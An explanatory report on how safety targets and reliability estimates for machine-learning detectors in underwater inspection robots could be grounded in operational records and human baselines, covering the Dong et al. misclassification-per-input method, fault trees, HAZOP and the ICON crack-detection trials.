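# Operational performance data for machine learning in underwater robots and other new AI applications

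## Underwater robots and the records a safety target needs

Underwater robots are uncrewed vehicles that survey the seabed and inspect structures such as ship hulls, pipelines, power cables, offshore oil and gas equipment and wind turbine foundations. Many now use machine learning (ML), which means that engineers trained some of their software on data instead of writing it rule by rule. An ML component, such as a program that detects corrosion in camera images, makes mistakes at some rate, and the people who rely on the robot have to decide what rate they will accept.

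A safety target is the highest rate of a stated harmful event that people accept for a system. One way to set it is to require the robot to do at least as well as whoever did the job before. Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, propose this for systems with ML components, borrowing a principle from safety regulation called "globally at least equivalent". Applying it requires knowing how often the people failed and how often the robot fails, but records of both are scarce for underwater inspection.

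### The vehicles and their work

A remotely operated vehicle (ROV) is an underwater robot that a human pilot steers through a cable. An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) has no cable and carries out its mission without a pilot. NOAA, the US government's ocean agency, also distinguishes the two by the cable in *What is the difference between an AUV and a ROV?* According to the AUV Field Manual, AUVs suit surveys along pre-programmed lines, and ROVs suit close, detailed work in which a person reacts to what the camera shows.

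Gliders are slow, long-endurance AUVs with wings and no propeller. DOSITS's *Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* explains that a glider pumps oil from a rigid tank inside the hull to a flexible bladder outside, which changes its buoyancy and makes it rise or sink. The wings turn some of that vertical motion into forward motion. Gliders travel at about 25 centimetres per second, or half a knot, according to DOSITS's *Underwater Gliders*. Scientists mostly use them to measure the ocean on missions of weeks or months, and seldom for inspection. Gliders matter here because they spend so long at sea and people have kept records of what went wrong.

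ROVs do most of the close inspection. *Study of the Advantages and Disadvantages of Shore-Based ROV Inspections and Operations* (Thieme, Grøtli and colleagues, 2025), a report by the research institute SINTEF for Norway's offshore safety regulator, describes the work. The vehicles range from 3-kilogram units that one person can drop over the side to five-tonne machines. Two pilots usually operate each ROV. One flies the vehicle and keeps its cable clear of the structure, and the other works the arms. An inspector in the same control room directs the pilots to the places that matter and collects the data. Cameras show cracks and corrosion, and sonar shows whether a pipeline has shifted or hangs unsupported over a dip in the seabed. Some checks need contact, such as pressing a probe against the steel to measure its protection against corrosion.

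Autonomy is reaching these jobs unevenly. *LOTUSim-Energy* (2026), a paper on a simulator for offshore wind maintenance, assigns checks of a cable's route and burial depth to AUVs and uncrewed surface boats running automatically, but leaves corrosion-protection checks to ROVs under a pilot's full or shared control. The company Greensea IQ presents its Bayonet Sweep vehicle as a way for navies and ports to search ship hulls without sending divers into the water, according to Marine Technology News' *Greensea IQ Launches Autonomous Hull and Infrastructure Inspection Robot* (2026). At the Seagreen wind farm off Scotland, the company Beam sent an AI-driven AUV to inspect the turbines' steel-lattice foundations, as OE Digital's *Beam's AI-Driven AUV Put to Work at Scottish Offshore Wind Farm* (2024) reported. TechInformed noted that a person would previously have piloted such an inspection remotely.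 Beam says its vehicle cuts inspection time by up to half, but that figure doesn't measure how many defects the vehicle misses.

Thieme and colleagues estimate that conventional ROVs, launched from crewed ships, carry out 90 to 99 percent of ROV inspection, maintenance and repair operations on the Norwegian continental shelf. People therefore still do this work every day, and anyone who wanted to measure human performance for the comparison could do so.

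### Where machine learning sits in the vehicle

The most familiar use is detection, in which a trained network marks objects such as cracks, anodes or rubbish in camera or sonar images. These networks do well on the kinds of object they were trained on but struggle with others, which *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Perception in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) gives as a reason to try more general models. Camera images also vary in quality because light fades with distance underwater and suspended particles scatter it. The same network may receive sharp images in the morning and hazy brown ones in the afternoon.

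Mapping combines many images or sonar returns into a three-dimensional model of a structure, and learned software can help match the views. In docking, a robot kept on the seabed returns to its charging station. A learned detector could find the station, but a robot can dock autonomously without one. The system in *Docking and Persistent Operations for a Resident Underwater Vehicle* (Günzel, Kasparavičiūtė and colleagues, 2026) relies on printed square markers and conventional filtering of the sensor signals.

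Machine learning can also diagnose faults in the vehicle itself. *Machine Learning Advances within NDSF* (Dalpe, Kelley and Bowen, 2025) describes a network trained at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution on voltage and charge readings from 100 dives of the AUV Sentry. The network learns to reproduce the readings of a healthy battery. As the battery ages, the network reproduces its readings less accurately, and the growing error serves as a warning sign. The software runs after the dive, and running it on board in real time is future work.

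Panetsos and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *Fault Diagnosis for Underwater Vehicles using Moving Horizon Estimation and Gaussian Processes*, look for failing thrusters instead. Their method first estimates the force on the vehicle that a physical model cannot explain. A statistical model, trained on data from normal operation, then predicts how much unexplained force is normal for the vehicle's current motion. If the difference between the two fits the pattern of one weakened thruster, the method identifies that thruster and estimates how much thrust it has lost. They chose this approach partly because training on examples of faults requires data that are often hard to get.

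A mistake in one of these parts can spread to the others. *Underwater Embodied Intelligence for Autonomous Robots* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes how poor sensing can bias the planned route. The biased route can then push the vehicle into motion that is unstable or uses too much energy, which makes the sensing worse. A detector's error rate is therefore a different quantity from the robot's failure rate, and engineers need another method, such as the fault trees that Dong and colleagues use, to estimate the second from the first.

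### Events, exposure and conditions

Operational performance data are records of how a system behaved in real use. A usable record has events, exposure and conditions. Events are what went wrong or right. Exposure is the amount of operation over which the events were counted, measured in missions, hours, kilometres or objects encountered. Conditions are anything that could change the rate of events, such as depth, current, water clarity and software version.

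Faults and losses need separate counts. A fault is any recorded malfunction or incident, whether or not it did harm, while a loss is an event after which nobody recovers the vehicle. A worn thruster may only slow a mission or end it early, so faults can be common on a vehicle that has never been lost, and using the fault rate as a loss rate would badly overstate the risk of loss. Misses by an ML detector are harder to count because the vehicle registers no malfunction when the detector overlooks a crack. The miss is recorded only if someone inspects the same steel again.

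An invented example shows how exposure and conditions affect a count of missed defects. Two robots, A and B, spend a year looking for worn anodes, which are metal blocks that corrode in place of the nearby steel. Divers, who we assume find every worn anode, then check the same structures and find that robot A missed 41 and robot B missed 60.

| | Robot A: missed, of those encountered | Robot B: missed, of those encountered |
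|---|---|---|
| Clear water | 1 of 100 (1%) | 36 of 1,800 (2%) |
| Murky water | 40 of 400 (10%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |
| All water | 41 of 500 (8.2%) | 60 of 2,000 (3%) |

A did better than B in both clear and murky water. A also has the better raw count, but B looks much better once we divide by the number of worn anodes each robot encountered. B has the lower average only because it spent nearly all its year in clear water, where the job was easy. A harbour authority with murky water that bought B because of its 3 percent average would get about 12 percent.

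The harbour authority needs its own operational profile, meaning how often each kind of input or situation occurs in its real use. If half the worn anodes at a site lie in murky water, the rates in the table imply that A will miss 5.5 percent of the site's worn anodes and B 7 percent. Dong and colleagues argue that the reliability of software in general depends on what its users do with it, so an assessment has to include the profile. Their measure for an ML classifier, the probability of misclassification per input (pmi), is an average over that profile.

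In docking trials by Günzel and colleagues, an ROV docked from the front in all 13 attempts in shallow water with good visibility. At 90 metres, with the same waypoints, it succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts from the front, 7 of 10 from the left and 6 of 10 from the right. After the team moved the side approaches further out from the station, it succeeded in 10 of 10 from the left and 9 of 10 from the right. The paper's headline success rate is 90 percent. Pooling all fifty attempts at depth gives 82 percent, the thirty made before the change give 73 percent, and the front approach plus the two corrected side approaches give 93 percent. None of these figures is false, but they measure different things, and a reader can tell what each one measures only because the team recorded the approach direction, depth and waypoints with the results.

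Even so, thirteen successful dockings in a row is a small sample. A vehicle that failed one docking in five would still achieve that between 5 and 6 percent of the time. The team also used measurements of the water current to pick suitable times for operations at depth, so a robot that has to dock in whatever current is running might do worse.

### What does not count as operational data

A benchmark score is the share of right answers on a fixed collection of test cases, and it is good for comparing methods. Panetsos and Kyriakopoulos list three learning-based fault-diagnosis methods that researchers tested on the same recordings from one vehicle, Haizhe, with later methods improving on earlier ones. But whoever assembled the collection decided how many damaged propellers it would contain, so the score doesn't measure how often propellers break at sea. It also doesn't measure how well a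 method would work on another vehicle.

Simulation can provide as much exposure as a developer will pay for, but only under conditions the programmer thought to include. Günzel and colleagues chose their docking markers in a simulator that had no detailed model of light underwater. At 90 metres, poor visibility turned out to be one of the main sources of error. Rigging equipment covered some of the markers, and fish, which probably few simulators include, swam in front of others.

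Tests on real hardware come closer, but they also leave things out. Panetsos and Kyriakopoulos ran their thruster diagnosis in a laboratory tank and assumed that outside disturbances were negligible, which is reasonable in a tank but much less so in a tidal channel. The Italian contractor Saipem put its FlatFish inspection drone through acceptance tests for the Brazilian oil company Petrobras before any use in the field. Offshore Energy's *Saipem's subsea drone clears tests with Petrobras ahead of offshore deployment* describes the test setting as a controlled environment. Passing shows that the drone can perform the functions in the contract, but only the deployment can show how often it will fail to perform them off Brazil.

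Maintenance logs come from real use, but they list work done, such as replacing a sensor, topping up hydraulic oil or changing a thruster. They contain little about uneventful dives. A log becomes operational data when someone links each repair to a mission and also counts the missions that needed no repairs.

### The human record and the machine record

Comparing a robot with people requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people doing the task the robot takes over, and a record of the robot's performance. Even if both are sound, the comparison is worthless when they measure different things.

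In a human inspection by ROV, the inspector can ask the pilot to go back for a second look. A machine record that covers only the image detector leaves out that second look, so it describes a smaller job than the human team's. The fair comparison is between the whole human team and the whole arrangement that replaces it, including anyone who reviews the robot's images afterwards.

The safety target and the records must also define the event in the same way. Somebody must decide how large a crack has to be for overlooking it to count as a miss, and whether it also counts if the inspector saw the crack but mistook it for marine growth. Inspection engineers account for size with the probability of detection, the chance that an inspection finds a defect of a given type and size. False alarms need a separate count because a detector could avoid every miss by flagging everything.

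A failure rate also depends on the unit of exposure. If a crack appears in thirty successive video frames and a detector flags it only in the last, the detector has missed it in twenty-nine frames but still found the crack. Human inspectors report cracks, so cracks are the unit to use. The choice of unit matters for whole vehicles too. In 1,000 hours a glider covers about 900 kilometres, while a propeller-driven AUV moving six times as fast covers 5,400. If each has one fault in that time, their fault rates per hour are equal, but the glider's rate per kilometre is six times as high.

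The industry's knowledge of human performance is mostly qualitative. Some interviewees told Thieme and colleagues that inspectors tire after days in front of a screen and find it hard to catch every detail along a pipeline. This is a believable and useful reason to expect misses, but it does not give a miss rate. The SINTEF team held nine interviews with 24 people, which they acknowledge is too few for statistics. They also found it difficult to estimate how much the newer ROV methods are used, for instance in kilometres of pipeline or number of facilities inspected, so the exposure for those methods is uncertain too.

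### Three parties, each with part of the picture

The missing numbers would have to come from three parties: the manufacturer, which builds the vehicle or its software; the operator, which runs the missions; and the end user, which owns the inspected asset or relies on the results. One company can fill two of these roles. Some oil companies run their own ROVs, and some service companies belong to the same group as the firm that supplies the vehicles.

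Only the manufacturer knows what data trained a detector, what changed between two software versions and which weaknesses were found in development. It may also hear of the same fault from several customers who never speak to one another. But it knows only about its own product. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) describes how the software on modern vessels often comes from several vendors and is integrated late, which produces emergent behaviour that is hard to verify. If an underwater robot were assembled the same way, each vendor would have only part of the explanation for a fault.

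The operator has the exposure data. Its crews know how many dives they made, how many they cut short, what the current was like and when a pilot had to take over. With an AUV, they are also the first to get the raw data, which stay on drives on board until someone recovers the vehicle. But the operator often cannot know whether the inspection was right, because a smooth mission with a clean report looks the same from the ship whether the pipeline was sound or the detector missed a crack.

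That knowledge reaches the end user, the asset owner, sometimes years later. The owner holds the results of earlier inspections, orders the repairs and finds out about any leak. By comparing a new finding with an old clean report, the owner can discover a miss that neither the operator nor the manufacturer could have seen. However, the owner needs the operator's records to tell how murky the water was during the earlier inspection, and the manufacturer's records to tell which version of the detector was running.

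Commercial arrangements may be further separating survey data from the records of how the robots performed. Laursen (2026), in *Surveys, Offshore Energy Inspections Leverage Autonomous Technology*, reports a rise in "data-as-a-service" deals, in which a customer pays for the survey data from a particular project instead of owning robots for the long term. The customer gets the pictures of the pipeline, but the company that ran the robot keeps the records of hours, aborted dives and faults unless the contract requires it to share them.

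## The inspection-vehicle safety case that lacked a human baseline

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Some regulators require one, as the UK does for nuclear energy. In 2021 a British research team, partly funded by the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, worked out what a safety case would look like for an AUV that inspects underwater assets with an ML detector. They could trace how a detector's mistake might endanger a pipeline, and they had a method for estimating how often the detector would be wrong, but they had no figure for an acceptable error rate. They wanted to base that figure on the performance of human divers and pilots, records of which might not exist.

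Zhao, Huang and colleagues released the work in December 2021 as a preprint, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components*. The 2022 journal paper by Dong and colleagues is a revised version from largely the same team, with added trials on a wheeled robot.

### The vehicle and its mission

The AUV was a customised BlueROV2, a small vehicle with eight thrusters, a stereo camera, sonar and enough onboard computing to run without a pilot. The team had one in the laboratory but ran the case study in a simulator, using a virtual test tank with the same dimensions as their real wave tank. They collected training images in a larger virtual pool so that the detector would not overfit to the tank.

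On each mission the vehicle follows a series of waypoints, recognises and inspects certain objects, avoids obstacles and then docks. The detector was YOLOv3, a neural network that drew a box around each object it found and assigned the object to one of six classes: pipe, gas tank, gas canister, oil barrel, floating ball or docking cage.

The team began with mission properties, the conditions a successful mission has to satisfy. Different parties care about different ones. A wind farm's owner worries about the foundations and cables, the inspection company also worries about its vehicle, and a regulator may care more about the environment. Four properties depend on the detector. The vehicle must recognise every asset on its inspection list, hit nothing, keep a minimum distance from each asset it has recognised, and dock safely.

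### How a wrong label brings the vehicle too close

To find out what could violate these properties, the team used a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. In a HAZOP, experts divide the system into parts and the flows between them. They combine each flow with guide words such as "no", "more" or "late" and discuss what each combination would mean. For a pipe in a chemical plant, "more" might mean too much water. The experts write down what could cause that, what it would lead to and how to prevent it.

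Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022) adapted the method to ML in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, using the same project's AUV as their example. Under the guide word "no", no data flow from the camera to the classifier, so the vehicle may take no action and the current can push it off course. A second guidance system based on sound would help, as would a rule to keep the maximum safe distance whenever the vehicle is uncertain. They also applied the guide words to the process of building a detector, where "less" means too little data. Wrongly labelled training images can cause low accuracy later. Qi and colleagues call this a latent hazard because a wrong label cannot cause a collision with a pipeline by itself.

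The most important entry for the safety target covers the data that the detector sends to the obstacle-avoidance and path-planning software. The guide word is "wrong value" and the cause is misclassification. Dong and colleagues list erratic navigation, an unsafe distance to assets, a collision and a failed inspection as possible consequences.

A HAZOP table is hard to use in calculations because one deviation can have several causes and several consequences. The team therefore wrote out event chains, each linking one cause to one consequence. In their published example, the detector misclassifies an asset, three intermediate events follow, and the vehicle ends up too close to the asset. This is plausible because the vehicle keeps the minimum distance only from things it has classified as assets, so the rule wouldn't apply to a pipeline it had misclassified as something harmless.

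A fault tree joins such chains together. The unwanted outcome, here the loss of a safe distance, is at the top, and the failures of single components are at the bottom. Logic gates connect them. An OR gate means any one of several failures is enough, and an AND gate means all of them have to happen.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the vehicle comes too close only if the detector mislabels a pipe and a sonar backup also fails. If the chances are 1 in 100 and 1 in 50, and the failures are independent, both happen together 1 time in 5,000. Engineers can also work backwards from the risk they can tolerate. If that risk is 1 in 5,000 and the backup fails 1 time in 50, the detector can be wrong up to 1 time in 100. Multiplying the chances is not valid if one cause, such as a power failure, can disable both the detector and the backup.

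Working down the tree gives the ML component's allowance only once someone has set a number at the top. Dong and colleagues write the allowance as a symbol, P_req. Qi and colleagues list "classifier reliability for critical objects >X" among their mitigations but don't give a value for X.

### What the detector's test scores measure

The team had results for the detector on test images, which Zhao and colleagues report as average precision for each class. Average precision combines the share of the detector's boxes that are right with the share of real objects it finds, and a perfect detector scores 1. A box counts as right if the area it shares with the true box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, is large enough.

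| Object | Loose threshold (50% overlap) | Strict threshold (75% overlap) |
|---|---|---|
| Gas tank | 0.993 | 0.768 |
| Pipe | 0.971 | 0.725 |
| Docking cage | 0.911 | 0.337 |
| Floating ball | 0.909 | 0.425 |
| Gas canister | 0.874 | 0.603 |
| Oil barrel | 0.843 | 0.579 |
| Mean | 0.917 | 0.573 |

A box of the right size passes the loose threshold if it is off to one side by up to a third of its width, and the strict threshold if it is off by up to a seventh. The journal version gives only the loose scores, so readers can't see how badly the detector placed its boxes around the docking cage. Poor placement might not matter for detecting that a cage is present, but it could matter a good deal for steering into one.

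Neither column gives a failure rate. A mean average precision of 0.917 does not mean that the detector finds 92 percent of objects, and an analyst cannot use it in a fault tree as the probability of a misclassification.

### The probability of misclassification per input

For the fault tree the team defined the probability of misclassification per input (pmi), which they write as λ:

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

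Here x is an input, such as a camera image. I(x) equals 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. Op(x) is the operational profile, the probability density of x being the next input. The integral is therefore the probability that the classifier gets the next input wrong. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines the failure probability of a learned model in much the same way.

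The definition assumes that successive inputs are independent. Neighbouring video frames are not, so Dong and colleagues count only the frame in which an object first becomes large enough in the picture. Among misclassifications, they count only those relevant to safety.

Nobody can check every possible image, so the team divides the inputs into m small regions, or cells, and replaces the integral with a sum:

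λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Op₁ is the chance that the next input falls in the first cell, and λ₁ is the chance that the classifier is wrong on an input from that cell. The harbour authority with half its anodes in murky water would use the same sum with two cells. The team makes the cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same true label. They estimate each cell's share of the operational profile by smoothing the collected data, and its error rate by testing the classifier on random inputs from that cell.

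They demonstrated the method on a small problem set by Siemens Mobility, in which a classifier labels points on a square. With 62,500 cells, the estimated pmi was 0.0049, or about 5 errors per 1,000 inputs, while the error rate on the ordinary test set was 0.0180, or 18 per 1,000. Weighting all cells equally would have given 0.0030. Weighting them by the operational profile gave a higher estimate because the classifier made most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where the data were also densest.

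The gap between 5 and 18 errors per 1,000 is large, but the lower figure is not necessarily the better one. Many cells contain no collected data, so their true labels are unknown. For those cells, the team runs the classifier on random points and treats the majority answer as the true label. If the classifier is wrong about an entire cell, its wrong answer becomes the label it is checked against, and the cell appears to have almost no errors. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the classifier performs very badly in some regions.

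The published upper bound, at 97.5 percent confidence, is 0.004899, barely above the estimate. This matches the paper's formula only if the figure listed as the variance, 0.000004, is the standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound should be about 0.0088. Either way, the bound accounts only for uncertainty in the estimates, not for the chance that the assumptions are wrong.

Camera images are much harder. Each image in the AUV study consisted of 196,608 numbers, far too many to divide into cells. The team used a second neural network to compress each image to eight numbers, estimated the operational profile from those, and then tested a random sample of regions around real images. They also retrained the detector on images altered to fool it (adversarial training). The retrained detector had a lower estimated pmi but also a lower mean average precision, 0.854 instead of 0.917, so a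 buyer's choice between the two detectors would depend on which measure the seller showed them.

The pmi also combines errors with different consequences. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) separates false alarms from misses and treats the failure probability as their sum. That would suit inspection, since a false alarm may require a second look while a miss can leave a crack in place for years. Besides classifying objects, the detector has to locate them correctly, detect them in time and track them afterwards, but Dong and colleagues left out the arguments for these other tasks.

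### Whether the data represent real use

The calculation depends on the assumption that the collected data represent real use. Dong and colleagues admit that this may not hold, because developers usually collect similar numbers of images for every class so that the detector learns all of them. Their own images came from a virtual pool containing six objects. The resulting estimate applies to that pool and could be very different for a pipeline half buried in silt.

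*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) gives an example from chatbots. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9 percent on one set of reading questions and 55.2 percent on another, so its estimated reliability depended heavily on the assumed mix of the two. Records from real use can correct the assumed mix, but they may include few examples of some important kinds of task.

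Dong and colleagues suggest reweighting the data with help from experts and records of similar products, or estimating the profile while the system is running. Estimating the profile requires images but no labels, so an operator could contribute by keeping the footage from ordinary dives, even if nobody has marked the cracks in it.

Engineers can calculate how much to allow for use outside the tested conditions. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car's stop-sign detector whose probability of missing a sign without warning must be at most 0.002. To show this with 99.99 percent confidence, the detector has to miss fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 test images. If 0.0005 of its uses fall outside the tested conditions, for instance because the car has crossed a border, Kläs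 and colleagues assume that it fails every time, since nobody has tested it there. Those failures make up a quarter of the permitted 0.002 and leave about 0.0015 for failures within the tested conditions. If 0.002 of the uses fell outside, even a perfect test result would only just meet the target. An underwater detector tested in clear water could reach its limit in the same way when the water near the seabed turns cloudy.

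### Where the target could come from

Existing safety standards did not fit systems with ML components, so Dong and colleagues turned to four principles that regulators already use to decide how much risk is acceptable.

UK law requires whoever is responsible for a risk to reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means until the cost and effort of reducing it further would be unreasonable. Under this principle, an AUV's designers should add the sonar backup if it is cheap and effective, but the principle does not give them a number to put at the top of the fault tree.

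The "globally at least equivalent" rule, which makes the existing system the minimum, comes from French railway law. The US Food and Drug Administration applies a similar principle, substantial equivalence, to medical devices, where the maker shows that a new device is equivalent to one already on the market. Both principles can produce a number only if someone has measured the existing system.

The principle of minimum endogenous mortality bases its risk limit on natural death rates. A new system should not significantly increase the risk of death for the part of the population least likely to die of natural causes. This limit can be set without any records of divers, but it concerns deaths. An uncrewed vehicle that scrapes a cable or overlooks corrosion will seldom kill anyone directly, so the principle would barely apply to most of what can go wrong in an inspection.

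For an inspection AUV, the existing system is a diver or an ROV with its pilot. Dong and colleagues considered the average performance of these divers and pilots a promising basis for the target. They pointed to self-driving cars, where researchers have studied targets from as safe as human drivers to a hundred times safer, and to medical diagnosis, where doctors are the benchmark. Civil aviation also based its targets on accident rates that people had accepted. Since divers and pilots presumably did the inspections before AUVs, the same approach should work underwater.

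They then warned that a lack of historical or statistical data on human performance could be an obstacle, though they did not report searching for such data. They called it "an urgent lesson learnt" that everyone involved with AUVs, especially manufacturers, operators and end users, should collect and summarise the data.

The appeal is one sentence long and does not specify what to record. Its literal wording covers only data on divers and pilots. But the stated reason is that ML on AUVs is new and still developing, and a comparison also needs the robot's results, so it makes more sense to collect both.

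### Is the average diver the right comparison?

Comparing the robot with people is useful in practice because an asset owner who does not send the robot will send a diver or an ROV instead. But the robot does the job differently, and some of its failures have no human equivalent. For example, a diver often has to touch the structure, so it makes little sense to count how often divers come closer than the minimum distance. For that event, it would be better to compare damage to the asset.

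Equal miss rates can also have different consequences. Kläs and colleagues note that software in the same state always gives the same output for the same input. If a diver has a 10 percent chance of missing each crack, independently at every inspection, only 1 percent of the cracks remain undetected after two inspections. A robot that always misses the same 10 percent will still have missed them after ten. Real cases lie between these two, since the light and camera angle change from visit to visit and some cracks are hard for every diver to find. Still, a safety target for repeated inspections needs to cover repeated misses, which an average miss rate per inspection does not show.

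Comparing only miss rates also leaves out benefits. A robot that misses slightly more cracks than a diver might still be the better choice, because nobody has to go into the water.

The other objection is that the human miss rate may be too high to use as a target. An owner who tolerated tired inspectors for lack of an alternative may not accept as many misses from a new machine. Targets for self-driving cars span a hundredfold range, which shows that measuring the human rate still leaves much to decide. A lax target also gives a manufacturer little reason to improve a detector that already meets it.

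Kläs and colleagues address this last problem by requiring two separate arguments. The first shows that the system meets a numerical target, which may come from minimum endogenous mortality or from a positive risk balance, meaning that the system does less harm overall than what it replaces. The second shows that the developers have reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable. Their example is a device that warns of a small risk people used to accept without warning. Even an unreliable device would be better than none, so the numerical target would be easy to meet, but the developers would still have to fix whatever they reasonably could. Likewise, if an AUV misses as many cracks as divers do and a cheap second pass would halve the misses, the operator should make it.

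This is a good answer to the worry about lax targets, but it does not solve the problem of repeated misses, which needs its own target, or supply the missing human data. A safety case can argue from ALARP without human data. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) describes one such case, which Hartsell and colleagues wrote in 2021 for a BlueROV2 that follows pipelines. They identified the hazards and argued that they had reduced each risk as far as practicable. A pipeline's owner can learn from such an argument what the designers did about each hazard, but not whether an ROV pilot would have been safer.

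### Assurance work since 2022

Later work has strengthened the robot's side of the argument. *ACCESS* (2024) builds an assurance case, a broader category that includes safety cases, around a model of a real AUV's control software. The UK's National Oceanography Centre developed the vehicle with several companies. A computer can evaluate parts of the case automatically, which helps when the design keeps changing.

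*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) adds a mathematical proof about an AUV's safety monitor, the component that steps in when the vehicle is about to break a safety rule. A proof-checking program confirmed that the monitor, as modelled, can never deadlock, or get stuck with no possible next step. The proof covers every behaviour of the model, which testing could not do, but the monitor can still receive a wrong label from the detector.

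Another BlueROV project, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, combined several of these methods for a vehicle that follows pipes or cables. According to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the team wrote a structured safety argument, verified properties of the neural networks that interpret the sonar images, and added monitors that check the vehicle while it runs. The uncertain environment and the vehicle's partial perception of it remain open problems.

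Testing has also moved beyond simulation. In *Onboard Vision and MPC Navigation for Underwater Robots* (2026), a physical BlueROV2 docked autonomously while running a YOLO detector on board, and a motion-capture system recorded the vehicle's true position.

Evidence from real operation remains harder to get. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) says that the assurance case for an underwater robot must show that it performs consistently in repetitive tasks without growing riskier, which takes records from many missions. DNV, which assesses the safety of ships and offshore equipment, lacks evidence on how to integrate vision-language models reliably into underwater robots, according to *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Perception in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software*. These models can describe objects that nobody trained them to detect. The study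 tested four of them on two public collections of underwater images. One, LLaVA, was highly confident, but its confidence poorly predicted whether its answers were right. On a vehicle like the one in the 2021 study, this would weaken the rule to keep the maximum safe distance when uncertain, because the rule works only if the model's confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong.

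## Records of how well divers and ROV pilots perform

Finding cracks in welded steel is the best-measured part of human performance in underwater inspection. In the 1990s oil companies, the European Commission and a British regulator paid for trials in which inspectors searched for cracks that the organisers had already measured. Two recent studies of ROV piloting, one from Norway and one from Florida, contain much less that could be used in a safety target.

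### How a detection curve is built

Large cracks are easier to find than small ones, so engineers plot the probability of detection as a curve that rises with crack size. They get the curve from blind trials, in which inspectors examine steel specimens without knowing which are cracked and which are sound. Afterwards the organisers normally cut the specimens open to measure the real cracks. They group the cracks by size and divide the number found in each group by the number present. The sound specimens show how often inspectors report cracks that don't exist.

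Analysts can also fit one smooth curve to all the results. TWI's *Review of statistical methods used in quantifying NDT reliability* (2003) names two shapes that have suited several applications (NDT is non-destructive testing, or inspection that leaves the part intact). One is the log-odds model:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b ln(s)

Here p is the probability of detection, s is the size of the flaw, and a and b are numbers fitted to the trial results. If neither shape fits the results, the analyst has to look for another.

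The share of cracks found in a trial is only an estimate, and Brennan (2013), in *Risk Based Maintenance for Offshore Wind Structures*, gives a rule for how far to trust it. If inspectors find all N cracks in a size group, the confidence C that the true probability of detection is at least p is

C = 1 − pᴺ

With 29 cracks and p = 0.9, C is just over 95 percent, because inspectors who find 90 percent of such cracks would find 29 in a row less than 5 percent of the time. Engineers call this standard 90/95. At the same confidence, finding five out of five cracks supports a claimed detection rate of only about 55 percent.

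Brennan's example comes from a trial of one method on cracks at the edges of welds in offshore tubular joints.

| Crack depth | Cracks in the trial | Cracks found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 mm | 199 | 72 | 36% |
| 1–2 mm | 42 | 32 | 76% |
| 2–3 mm | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| 3–5 mm | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 5–7 mm | 10 | 10 | 100% |

(The published table has 0 cracks found in the 3–5 mm row, next to a detection rate of 100 percent. This must be a misprint for 9.)

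Twenty cracks between 2 and 3 mm deep are too few to support a sales claim that the method finds 95 percent of cracks in that range. Brennan says that equipment manufacturers in particular often misunderstand or ignore this. He merges the 2–3 and 3–5 mm groups to reach 29 cracks and concludes that 5 mm is the smallest depth at which the method meets the 90/95 standard.

Even that overstates the result, because the inspectors missed one of the 29 cracks and the formula applies only if they miss none. With one miss, confidence in a 90 percent probability of detection drops to about 80 percent. A trial with one miss would need 46 cracks to reach 95 percent confidence.

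The 5 mm figure matters most when an inspection finds nothing. Brennan advises engineers to assume that a 5 mm crack is present, because the inspection could have missed one, and to calculate the steel's remaining life on that basis. If a robot with no detection curve reports that a weld is clean, the engineers don't know what crack depth to assume.

### The ICON trials

Many offshore structures are frames of welded steel tubes, and most of the joints are underwater. The ICON project (Inter Calibration of Offshore NDT) set out to measure how well inspectors could find and size fatigue cracks in these joints. Its sponsors included Shell, BP, Elf, British Gas, the contractor Saipem and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The European Commission also supported it.

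Such trials are expensive because they need so many cracks. Under the rule of 29, four size groups require 116 cracks for a single type of joint, plus sound joints to count false alarms. According to Brennan, making genuine fatigue cracks in large tubular joints is extremely costly, and cutting the joints open afterwards would destroy them. ICON therefore kept a library of joints with well-characterised cracks and reused them across trials, but this makes every result depend on how accurately those cracks were measured without cutting the steel.

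The project tested inspectors at three onshore centres and two offshore sites, and repeated some tests on the same joints. It drew two curves from the repeats, one combining the best performances and one the worst. It also plotted detection against false alarms.

Two of the methods were magnetic particle inspection and alternating current field measurement (ACFM). In magnetic particle inspection, the inspector magnetises the steel and applies fine magnetic particles, which gather at a crack and make it visible. In ACFM, a probe senses how a crack disturbs an electric current in the surface of the steel. Brennan plots detection rates against crack length for both methods and a third technique, but does not list the numbers. The detailed results went into software for the ICON User Group. *Inspection Reliability for Offshore Structures* (Dover, Brennan and colleagues, 2003) used that software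 to produce curves for the two methods and to study the influence of false indications.

That database is probably the best starting point for a human baseline on finding cracks underwater. But Brennan describes the inspectors only as a mix of operators, so it is unclear how many were working divers. ICON's curves also cover methods that involve going over a weld closely with an instrument, so they don't apply to an ROV inspector who watches hours of pipeline video for damage or a worn anode.

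Companies still share the cost of blind trials. *Performance assessment of NDT for corrosion under pipe supports (CUPS)* describes trials that HOIS, a joint industry project, ran on corrosion hidden where pipes rest on their supports. Those pipes are in industrial plants on land, but underwater inspection companies could share the cost of trials in the same way.

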